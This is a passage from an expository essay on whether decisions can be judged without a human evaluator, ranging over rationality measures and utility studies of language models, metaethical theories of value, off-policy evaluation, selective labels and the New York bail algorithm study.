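where the sum runs over all the options available. The number α is the chooser's sensitivity. At α = 0 the chooser picks at random, and as α rises it comes closer to always picking the best option. For a firm that cares only about average savings, the short cut has an expected utility of 0.9 on this scale and the usual road 0.833. A program with α = 20 would take the short cut on about 79% of trips, and one with α = 70 on about 99%.

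The evaluator has to estimate the chooser's beliefs and utilities from the same choices it uses to estimate α. A program that avoids the short cut may assign jams a high probability or a very low utility, and its choices look much the same either way. In simulations, Helzner could estimate α well but could not separate beliefs from utilities with a realistic amount of data.

He then tried the method on two models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task they chose which insurance claim to forward for investigation, and in the other they chose between gambles on urns, some with partly unknown contents. Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, then chose among two to four of them. Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. If α measures what it should, one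 might expect it to fall as the temperature rises.

| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

On the urns, GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest. The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

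Helzner says α can be used to compare conditions within one experiment, but not to rank models by how rational they are. A low α may come from careless choices, or from careful pursuit of something the formula leaves out. α also describes the whole procedure of assessing and choosing, so a fall in α doesn't show which stage got worse.

Helzner points out that someone who avoids urns with unknown contents can still get a high α if the estimate assumes they are pessimistic about those urns. By the same reasoning, a chooser that always sought the lowest payout might get a high α if the estimate assumed it believed the lowest-paying options paid the most. In Helzner's application, only his starting statistical assumptions make such beliefs less likely. The jam-seeking program might therefore score well on this measure too.

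### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent preferences on a larger scale. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each event. Each utility is a bell curve with a mean and a variance, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. If two events have means of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

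In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models became more capable. But consistent preferences weren't necessarily good. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

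That result depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o the same kind of comparison for 11 countries. When they offered a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They averaged the model's ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated rates of exchange, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Mazeika and colleagues had said that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly, so they could regard the neutral answers as another denial. Neither study shows which answers better predict what the model would do if lives were at stake.

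A forced choice can also hide a failure of completeness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for a preference, and they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The axioms allow indifference, but "depends" may mean that a model has no settled preference, and a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" makes this look like a preference.

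Even when a model's answers are consistent with each other, they may not predict its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. AI judges that didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. An auditor who found a model's answers consistent would therefore learn little about how hard it works for the outcomes it ranks highly.

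Models may also be inconsistent about what other people want, which matters if they shop for them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models make numerical judgements of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much someone would pay. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An agent that booked flights using a utility function fitted to a model's answers would be relying on a poor summary of those answers.

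Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little, and that the better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. Suppose a model would rather cure a stranger's mild illness than own a horse. It should then also prefer curing a serious illness to owning the horse. They took 100 statements from the earlier work, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison only if it never became less likely to choose a statement as the statement improved. This test is strict, since a single reversed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail. The standard GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of comparisons without extended reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%.

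The test also uses more than consistency, because Ajayi and colleagues needed to know which version of each statement was better. They had one AI model write the versions, asked human reviewers to pick out those that needed revision, and used another AI model to check the order. A model that consistently preferred the worse version of every statement would fail this test, but only because the researchers had already decided which version was worse.

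## Does the standard of good and bad have to come from human beings?

Ajayi and colleagues could run their test only because they had already decided which version of each statement was better. Few people would dispute that curing a serious illness is better than curing a mild one, but something must make that ranking correct, and the same is true of the haulage firm's ranking of a clear road above a jam. Philosophers have mostly given four answers: the aims of whoever is deciding, the kind of thing being judged, the responses of suitably placed valuers, and facts that hold whatever anybody thinks. These answers differ in how much the standard depends on human beings.

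### The decider's own ends

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone can't give anybody an aim. Reason can show a haulier which route is quicker, but wanting to arrive early is a passion, and no argument can prove or refute it. Hume even held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On his view, we can call a choice unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or uses means that don't serve its end.

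Bernard Williams worked out a more careful version in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). In his view, a person's reasons depend on where sound deliberation, with the facts corrected, would lead from the motivations she already has. Those motivations include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as desires. The simplest view in Hume's spirit is that she has a reason to do whatever she believes will satisfy one of her desires. Against this, Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man wants to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to. By the same reasoning, a haulier who wants to be a decent neighbour, but hasn't noticed that the short cut passes 300 homes, already has a reason to use the other road. A haulier doesn't have that reason if no sound reasoning from his present motives would bring him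 to care about the neighbours.

A decision can be judged by the decider's aims even if the decider isn't human. A fox that picks one of two dens has aims, and an observer can ask which den serves them better. The observer doesn't have to share those aims. Matthieu Queloz, in *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025), connects Williams's view with Williams's later interest in how someone can imaginatively take up another person's outlook without endorsing it. A script can also score routes by a firm's aims without endorsing them.

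Software makes it harder to say whose ends count. The program that looks for jams chooses well by its own ranking and badly by the firm's. If the program is only a tool, its choices are judged by the firm's ends. If it is a decider with ends of its own, both verdicts are true, each relative to different ends, and an auditor needs another reason to report one rather than the other.

A more common complaint is that this view counts ruthless decisions as good. On this view, a haulier who would happily ruin 300 households' sleep for $40 has decided well, provided he reasoned soundly. The philosopher Philippa Foot accepted something close to this in 1972, when she compared morality with etiquette. The rule against making personal remarks applies to a boor whether or not he cares about manners, but it gives him no reason to follow it unless he wants people to think him polite. Similarly, she wrote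 that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, 2018).

This seems a fair reply about the haulier's rationality. But anyone who judges him a villain is using a standard that doesn't come from his ends, so a decider's ends can't be the only source of standards.

### Kinds and functions

Peter Geach looked for standards in the kinds of things we judge, so that what makes a car good depends on what a car is. In *Good and Evil* (1956), he began with the grammar of the word "good". Suppose I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together we know that it is a red car. We could not learn that it is a good car by separately finding out that it is good and that it is a car. "Good" behaves more like "big", since a big flea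 is not a big animal.

Geach compared this with squaring a number. You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but each number still has a definite square. Likewise, no single quality makes everything good, but once we know what kind of thing we mean, what makes a good one doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. His opponents, a group of moral philosophers at Oxford, thought that people call things good mainly to commend them. Geach replied that someone who understood cricket but didn't care about it could explain what a good batting wicket is. And calling a man a good burglar doesn't commend him, except perhaps to a commando leader who needs one.

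The standard for a good heart doesn't come from people, unlike the standards of a game they invented, such as cricket. Larry Wright proposed in a 1973 paper that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump. A heart that thumps loudly and pumps weakly is therefore a bad one. Ruth Millikan argued in a 1984 book that, roughly, an organ's function is what its ancestors did that led to more organs of the same kind. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because the hearts it descends from pumped.

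Neither theory requires a designer, and Millikan's might even apply to software. Suppose a supplier tries hundreds of random variants of a routing program, copies the ones that save customers money, and deletes the rest without reading their code. Some piece of code could then have the function of saving money, even though no programmer wrote it for that purpose.

Foot took up the idea of function in *Natural Goodness* (2001), but she asked what part a feature plays in the life of a species, rather than how it evolved. Schwartz (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, explains that a feature is good in Foot's sense if some aspect of the organism's life needs it. Growth can go wrong in a fern but not in a rubbish heap. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head isn't defective if it can live as blue tits do. Levy (2009) says a slow deer is defective even if a trap happens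 to catch a swift one, much as decision analysts say that bad luck doesn't make a decision bad. Levy adds that a honeybee that doesn't dance, or a wolf that lives off the pack without contributing, is defective even if it doesn't suffer as a result.

According to Land's *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot*, Foot thought it absurd to treat these judgements as recommendations. Someone who says that an oak has good roots isn't advising anyone which roots to choose if they were an oak.

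A thing can be good of its kind and still be bad to have. A tapeworm's hooks may be excellent hooks and bad for its host. A routing program may be excellent at cutting costs, and the residents may still wish the firm had never bought it. In *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, Micah Lott separates being good *as* something from being good *for* someone, and the program can easily be good as a cost-cutter without being good for the residents. The standard for good cost-cutters doesn't settle whether the firm should own one at all.

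Geach accepted that a good chess move need not be a good human act. But he argued that human action is a special case, because nobody can avoid it. A burglar can give up burglary, but he must still choose how to act, so whether a way of acting is good or bad matters to him whatever else he wants. Foot later held a similar view, that a vicious person has a defective will much as a blighted cactus has defective flesh.

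It's hard to get from there to the firm's decision. A haulier might agree that human beings typically live by cooperating and still ask why he should. *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist* raises a general form of this problem: if the norms of our species are just objective facts about it, the naturalist hasn't shown how they guide someone deciding what to do. Even if Foot was right about people, a routing program doesn't belong to a species. We could classify it as a cost-cutter, a dispatcher or a piece of road safety equipment, and get a different standard each time. A thing's function seems to supply a usable standard when everyone agrees what the thing is for, as with a heart or a thermometer, but a much less usable one when people disagree about that.

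### What valuers would favour

Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never touches water. Similarly, some philosophers think a thing is good if valuers would respond to it in a certain way under the right conditions, even if none of them ever does.

Kawall describes Roderick Firth's 1952 paper on the "ideal observer" as perhaps the best-known explicit defence of one such theory. On Firth's theory, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everything, has no personal stake or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Without the restriction to non-moral facts, the definition would be circular, because the observer would already know what was right.

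To judge the short cut by this test, we would ask how an observer would react if they knew all about the traffic and could imagine both waking at 3 a.m. in each of the 300 houses and running a haulage firm that is short of money. No such observer exists, but the theory requires only that there be a fact about what one would feel. People, or perhaps software, could try to estimate it.

David Lewis offered a broader theory in *Dispositional theories of value*, which first appeared in 1989 (Lewis, 1999). He held that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. By "valuing" he meant wanting to want something, so an addict may desire a drug without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we have imagined the thing as fully as possible.

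Lewis saw that he had to say who "we" are. If "we" means human beings, the standard is a human one even though no human has to give a verdict. Firth's observer raises the same issue, because "otherwise normal" presumably means normal for a person. An intelligent octopus with the same information might not mind the noise.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, describes another view in this family, which starts from the attitudes that each creature already has. Something is valuable for a creature if the creature would still judge it valuable after testing its judgements against one another and revising them until they fitted together. Street gives the example of a man who thinks that someone's belonging to an "out-group" is a reason to treat that person worse. He is wrong by the standard of his own attitudes if that judgement wouldn't survive this testing.

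The obvious worry about all these theories is that they let value change when the valuers change. Cruelty, for example, might become good if human beings came to enjoy it, even after fully imagining it. Lewis denied that his theory quite implied this, but he conceded that "it comes too close for comfort". One way out is to define "good" in terms of the dispositions we actually have now. Cruelty would then remain bad even in a world where people liked it. But the people in that world could define their own word in terms of their own dispositions, and neither group would be making a mistake.

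A related worry is that people who seem to disagree about what is bad might not really disagree. If "bad" meant "I would disapprove", a resident who called the short cut bad and a haulier who denied it could both be speaking truly. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this point. His theory gives a moral claim the same meaning whoever makes it, so the resident and the haulier really do disagree about how an ideal observer would react. This answers the worry if all ideal observers would react alike, but Firth's conditions don't obviously guarantee that they would. Two observers who knew everything and had no stake might still differ over how many nights of lost sleep are acceptable to keep a firm in business.

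### Better whatever anyone thinks

G. E. Moore thought that some things are good regardless of how anyone would respond to them. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody ever has seen or could see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it was better that the beautiful one exist. His test is to imagine a thing entirely on its own and ask whether its existence would still be good. This excludes the thing's effects and anyone's admiration for it, so any goodness that remains can't consist in either.

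Many people have no strong feelings about the two worlds, and Moore himself later doubted that anything could be good without some consciousness in it. Geach would have refused to answer, because he thought "event", like "thing", doesn't name a kind that could supply a standard of goodness. In his view, Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event. If Geach is right, we can ask whether Tuesday's outcome was good for the firm or good for the households, but not whether it was simply good. Yet anyone who has to choose a road needs some way to compare the firm's gain with the households' loss, and judging the outcome separately for each doesn't provide one.

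Derek Parfit gave a more persuasive example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his future pain as everyone else does, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on another day, though he knows the agony will feel just as bad. His preferences may be perfectly consistent. If he is still choosing badly, consistency and the chooser's present aims don't determine what is good.

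David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), used the way people handle disagreement to argue that moral judgements aren't just reports of what we prefer. If one friend wants to see a film and another wants to play tennis, neither should insist, and tossing a coin would be fair. But if one of them wants to throw stones at a dog, the other needn't offer to toss a coin.

In her paper, Street attacks this position, which she calls realism and defines as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She argues that natural selection has enormously influenced those attitudes. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. The realist must say how this influence relates to the independent truths. If they are unrelated, our judgements could be mostly right only by an astonishing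 coincidence. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truths. But a simpler explanation is that certain attitudes led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true.

She applies the argument to pain, where realism is most tempting. Some patients on certain drugs report that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Suppose another drug made a patient enjoy it. If the sensation still counts as pain, it's implausible that he has a reason to stop it. If it no longer counts as pain because he doesn't mind it, then the badness of pain depends on an attitude.

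Enoch has replied that evolution could have pointed us towards the truth without our ancestors detecting it. If survival is at least somewhat good, then creatures that evolved to value survival will be right about that, and this is no coincidence. But this assumes that survival is good, which is the sort of judgement Street has called into question. Another common reply, set out in the Harvard seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that Street's argument would also show that our reasons for *belief* depend on our attitudes, and that this is absurd. Street says in a note that she thinks her argument does extend to reasons for belief, so she would not regard this as a refutation.

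Realists have a better reply about pain. They can agree that pain wouldn't be bad if nobody minded it, and claim only that its badness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about it. Parfit's man will mind the pain on Tuesday, whatever he thinks about Tuesdays now. Realists who reply this way give up some of the independence that Street attacked, but they keep the part needed to judge his decision.

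Even if realists are right, someone or something still has to find out which outcomes are better, and realism doesn't require that to be a human being. If Street is right about where our intuitions came from, realists have some reason to worry about how well human beings can tell which outcomes are better.

### When two correct rankings differ

Amartya Sen complicated the question in papers of 1982 and 1983 by arguing that the correct ranking of outcomes can depend on who is ranking them, which he called evaluator relativity. Suppose a lorry driver can prevent two other drivers from each killing a pedestrian, but only by running over one pedestrian himself. A bystander may judge one death better than two. Sen argued that the driver could correctly rank the same outcomes the other way round, because he is the killer in one of them.

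On this view, anybody in the driver's position should rank the outcomes as he does, so rankings are not all equally good. In a later paper, Sen compared the view with the observation that the sun and the moon look about the same size, which is true from the Earth and false from many other places. A camera on the Earth would record the same thing, so the observation doesn't depend on the observer's personality. Similarly, a script could apply the driver's ranking if it had a record of who did what.

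The philosopher Mark Schroeder objected in 2007 that it isn't clear what "better relative to the driver" means. It means neither better *for* him nor better in his opinion. A critic of Sen could say instead that one death is simply better than two, but that the driver still ought not to kill anyone. On both views, he should not run the pedestrian over, but an auditor who assigns a single number to each outcome and always prefers the higher one will tell him to do it.

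### Does every metric go back to a person?

One argument is that every evaluation is really a human evaluation. A script may produce the verdict, but somebody chose its metric. If the metric came from other software, somebody wrote that software, and so on back to a person. If this argument worked, we would not need to choose among these theories.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, support the first part of this. They argue that evaluation "is never neutral", because evaluators have to decide what to test, how to measure it, and which results count as good. For example, someone worried about an AI system spreading misinformation could measure how often its answers are false. But whether false answers mislead people depends on who reads them and in what setting, and the effect on public trust depends on things like fact-checking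 institutions. An evaluator who stops at the first measurement has decided what matters, even if a script does all the marking. The haulage firm does the same when it records delays but not noise.

This seems right, but it shows only that every evaluation involves values, not whose values they have to be or whether they are correct. A realist could accept all of it and add that some evaluators choose the right values and others the wrong ones.

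The fact that somebody chose a metric doesn't show that the evaluation is human. If a judgement belonged to whatever its standard originally came from, every human evaluation would belong to natural selection, since natural selection shaped many human values. That is implausible, because people can make their own judgements using standards they got from elsewhere, just as a girl who learned arithmetic from her father does her own sums.

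The argument also conflates how a standard arose with whether it is correct. A person typed the wrong sign into the program that looks for jams. The resulting standard came from a human being, but the firm would still be right to complain about it. Even someone who thinks that value depends on attitudes can make this distinction. Street describes evaluative truth as a function of the attitudes we have, "however we originally came to have them", and in the version she sketches, those attitudes must still survive scrutiny.

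The origin of a standard can be a reason to check it. If the company that collects tolls on the short cut also supplied the firm's scoring formula, a manager should examine the formula carefully. But she would have to judge it by what it rewards, since a company with a bad motive may still have supplied a good formula.

The argument does support holding people responsible for decisions made by machines. In our routing software example, a person chose the metric or chose to let a machine choose it, so the managers can't excuse keeping 300 households awake by pointing out that the program scored well.

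### A harm that nobody sees

One night a lorry on the short cut hits a hare. The driver doesn't notice. The hare drags itself into a ditch with a broken leg and dies there two days later, and nobody finds it. The log records a clear run and a saving of $100. On another night everything is the same except that the lorry misses the hare. The second outcome seems better, although no person judged the first or was worse off because of it.

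Most of the theories can explain this. On Foot's view, a hare that can't run has a defect, and that is a fact about hares. Firth's ideal observer would know about the hare and imagine its pain. Parfit would have called the pain bad whether or not anyone knew of it. On Street's account, the hare in the ditch does the valuing itself, without a human. She suggests that pain is a sensation that the creature having it unreflectively takes as counting in favour of whatever would stop it, and she thinks many or most animals can value things in this way.

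The theories disagree about whether the *firm* has a reason to care. Williams holds that it has one only if the people who run it would come to care after deliberating soundly from motives they already have. When Street discusses pain, she considers only the reasons it gives to the creature that feels it, so she leaves the managers' reasons open. A realist is more likely to say that the hare's pain gives everybody a reason, including a manager who doesn't like animals.

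The hare's death can be bad without a human evaluator, even though we are evaluating it now. We can describe a volcanic eruption from long before there were people, and our description didn't make it happen. Animals presumably felt pain then too when they broke their legs.

Who judges an outcome is therefore a separate question from whose interests count. A script can count hares that a human evaluator ignores. Even perfect market prices would include the hare only to the extent that someone would pay to save it. If the firm replaced its script with a manager who looked only at the savings column, the hares would be no better off. A collision sensor on the bumper might help them if the program's scoring rule gave some weight to a hare's death.

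## Can a record of outcomes judge decisions without a person?

Suppose the firm sets these disputes aside and adopts one number as its standard, the dollars each trip saves compared with the usual road. A program logs that number after every delivery. A single entry depends heavily on luck, but luck tends to even out over many trips, so a script could judge the routing program's policy by averaging the log if it has enough trips and compares the right ones.

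### Randomised trials

The most direct mechanical test is a randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies judge changes to their products, defines it as a test that randomly assigns users to two or more conditions. The haulage firm would assign trips instead of users, using a random number to choose the road for each trip.

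Lorries should be assigned to the short cut at random so that the trips include quiet and busy days in the right proportions. Suppose the traffic feed divides days into quiet ones (four in five), when the probability of a jam is 2%, and busy ones, when it is 42%. The overall probability is still 10%. If the program uses the short cut only on quiet days, those trips save $100 − $600 × 0.02 = $88 on average, and a manager who averaged them might expect $88 from every trip. But on busy days the short cut loses $152 on average, so always using it would save an average of only $40 per trip.

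How many trips does the firm need? The saving is either $100 or −$500, with a mean of $40, so its variance is 0.9 × 60² + 0.1 × 540² = 32,400 and its standard deviation is $180. The average over *n* trips has a standard error of 180/√*n*. By the usual 5% convention, the firm concludes that the true saving isn't zero only if the average is at least 1.96 standard errors away from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result when the true saving is $40, it needs $40 to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point. So

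40 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 180/√*n*, which gives *n* = (2.80 × 180/40)² ≈ 159.

In 159 trips the firm should expect about 16 jams, and it will pass the short cut if there are 19 or fewer.

This calculation assumes that the firm knows what the usual road would have cost on each trip. If it doesn't, and costs on the usual road vary just as much, the firm needs about 318 trips on each road. The calculation also assumes that one lorry's trip doesn't affect another's. If the firm tests the short cut with two lorries a day and then sends forty, the lorries may themselves cause jams that the trial would not have shown.

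A script can use the same log to grade the program's forecasts. Hullman and colleagues describe "proper" scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. Under one familiar rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a jam as 1 and a clear road as 0. If the true chance of a jam is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an average penalty of 0.09, while forecasts of 0% and 20% both average 0.10. With enough trips, the script could distinguish an overconfident program from an accurate one.

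### Judging a policy from old logs

Experiments can be expensive, and in medicine or education an untested policy might hurt people. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) gives these as the reasons for off-policy evaluation, which uses data from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do.

According to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), each entry in such a log contains the situation *x*, the action *a*, the reward *r*, and the propensity, which is the probability that the old policy would choose that action in that situation. If μ is the old policy and π the new one, the standard estimate of the new policy's average reward, as *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives it, is

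*R̂*(π) = (1/*n*) Σ [π(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*) / μ(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*)] *rᵢ*.

The fraction is a weight that makes an entry count for more if the new policy would choose that action more often than the old one did.

Suppose the old program picked the short cut at random with probability 0.2, and that 200 of its 1,000 trips used it and saved $40 on average. To estimate the average saving if the firm always used the short cut, we give each of those 200 trips a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because it stands in for five trips under the new policy. We give the other 800 a weight of zero. The estimate is 200 × 5 × $40 / 1,000 = $40 a trip. With so few short-cut trips, the standard error is about $13, so the true figure could easily be $20 or $60.

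The weights are more useful when the old program's choices depended on traffic. For example, it might have taken the shortcut with probability 0.9 on quiet days and 0.1 on busy ones.

| Days | All trips | Short-cut trips | Average saving on the short cut | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 800 | 720 | $88 | 1.11 |
| Busy | 200 | 20 | −$152 | 10 |

The plain average of the 740 short-cut trips is about $82, which is far too high. The weighted sum is $70,400 for the quiet days minus $30,400 for the busy ones, and dividing by 1,000 gives $40 again. But the correction relies on only 20 busy-day trips, each counted ten times, so one more jam among them would lower the estimate by $6.

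If the old program never took the short cut on busy days, the correction fails. The estimate is free of systematic error only if the old policy had some chance of choosing every action that the new policy might choose in the same situation, a condition statisticians call full support. Without any busy-day trips on the short cut, the formula gives $70.40 for always using it, which is wrong by $30.40, the amount the missing trips would have contributed. If the program never took the short cut on any day, every weight is zero and so is the sum. This zero isn't an estimate of anything, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

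*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* partly solves this problem. Suppose the program takes the short cut whenever it estimates the chance of a jam at below 15%. Trips at 14.9% and 15.1% are almost alike, so comparing them shows roughly how much the short cut saves near the cutoff, even though the program never chose at random. Applying that figure to days with a 40% chance of a jam requires assuming that the difference between the roads stays about the same, which is clearly false in this example.

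The cost to the 300 households is missing for a different reason. The firm has made plenty of short-cut trips, but nobody recorded the noise. With a million trips, the firm would know its average saving to within a standard error of 18 cents and still know nothing about the $60 that each trip costs the residents. Each trip loses $20 when that cost is counted, so more data would only make the firm surer of the average saving, which leads it to choose the wrong road.

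### When the decision hides the outcome

In many decisions, one of the options prevents anyone from seeing how the other would have turned out. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) is named after this problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a student advising a company that made very small loans. He had records of loans that human officers had approved, and wanted to know whether an algorithm would choose better. He could look up whether borrowers had defaulted on loans the algorithm would have refused, but he had no outcomes for loans that the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved.

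A randomised trial can avoid part of this problem. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, and its officers receive an algorithm's advice on a random half of them.

| | Applicants | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 1,000 | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Officers with advice | 1,000 | 650 | 580 | 70 |

We don't know how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But the two groups were formed at random, so each should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. The officers with advice approved 40 more of those people, so they must have wrongly refused about 40 fewer. They also made 10 more bad loans. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that the difference in errors between the groups can be calculated without observing the refused applicants' outcomes, as D'Amour explains.

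Whether the advice helped depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful refusal is as bad as a default, the advice helped, because there were 30 fewer mistakes overall. If a wrongful refusal is only a fifth as bad, the 40 fewer refusals are equivalent to 8 fewer defaults, which doesn't make up for the 10 extra defaults. As D'Amour points out, defaults mostly hurt the lender and wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant. A lender that scored the trial on its own losses would have little reason to count the refusals.

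The trial reveals less about an algorithm that works alone. Suppose the algorithm would approve everyone whom the officers without advice approved, plus 100 of the 400 applicants they refused. It would make 100 more bad loans than those officers if all 100 applicants would default, and 100 fewer wrongful refusals if all would repay. Those officers' records alone can't narrow this range. But D’Amour explains that an evaluator can narrow it by also using the records of the officers with advice, which show how some other loans turned out. The result is still a range, so the evaluator can judge whether the algorithm or the officers decide better only if the same one does better across the whole range.

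### Bail in New York

The best-known attempt to overcome selective labels is a study of bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law at the time of the study required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the decision looks like a pure prediction problem with a standard that the legislature had already set.

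In a 2018 paper, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on part of the data to predict each defendant's risk from the charge, criminal record and age, then compared its predictions with judges' decisions in other cases. The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were arrested again.

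Those figures show that judges released some very risky people, but not whether the algorithm would have chosen better overall, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. To test this, the researchers used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict ones release 80. The algorithm then chooses the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. We know how the remaining 80 behaved, because the lenient judges released them, and we can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judges released. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method "contraction".

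The strict judges seemed to pick their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk, and did not jail only the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing only 48.2% as many extra people, or jailed the same number of extra people and reduced crime by 75.8% more than they did.

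The figures usually quoted from the study come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm makes every decision. It could cut crime, including failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Contraction can't produce these figures, because the algorithm would release some people whom even lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. If judges jailed people for good reasons that never reached the file, such as threats made in the courtroom, the simulation would overstate the benefits. The contraction result doesn't depend on these estimates, so it is more convincing, though it covers a smaller change.

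### What else the judges might care about

Even if every outcome were known, the judges' decisions might be defensible because they were pursuing something that the algorithm didn't predict. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted-payoff bias for an evaluation that favours the algorithm because it scores only one of the human decision-maker's aims. For example, a dispatcher who keeps lorries off the short cut so that residents can sleep gives up $40 a trip, according to the firm's log. A script that used only the log would rate her as bad at predicting traffic.

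The researchers tested other goals they could measure. A judge might care mostly about violent crime, or about racial disparities in who goes to jail. In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and racial disparities at the same time. This rules out two of the more plausible defences of the judges' decisions. But a judge might also have released a risky defendant because he was the only person looking after his mother, and the data don't record that benefit.

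Later work has tried to distinguish judges' mistakes from unusual aims. A report by UChicago Crime Lab (2024) counts something as a systematic prediction mistake only if judges misestimate the risk for a group of defendants, as opposed to having their own views about which cases deserve bail. The report acknowledges that researchers don't know a judge's preferences. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make such mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. To make this kind of estimate, a researcher must assume that certain facts about a defendant matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. The data can't confirm that assumption, so the estimate still depends on a claim about what judges want or ought to want.

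In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did not do worse, so a court with this kind of record could find out which judges' overrides to trust, rather than trusting all of them or none.

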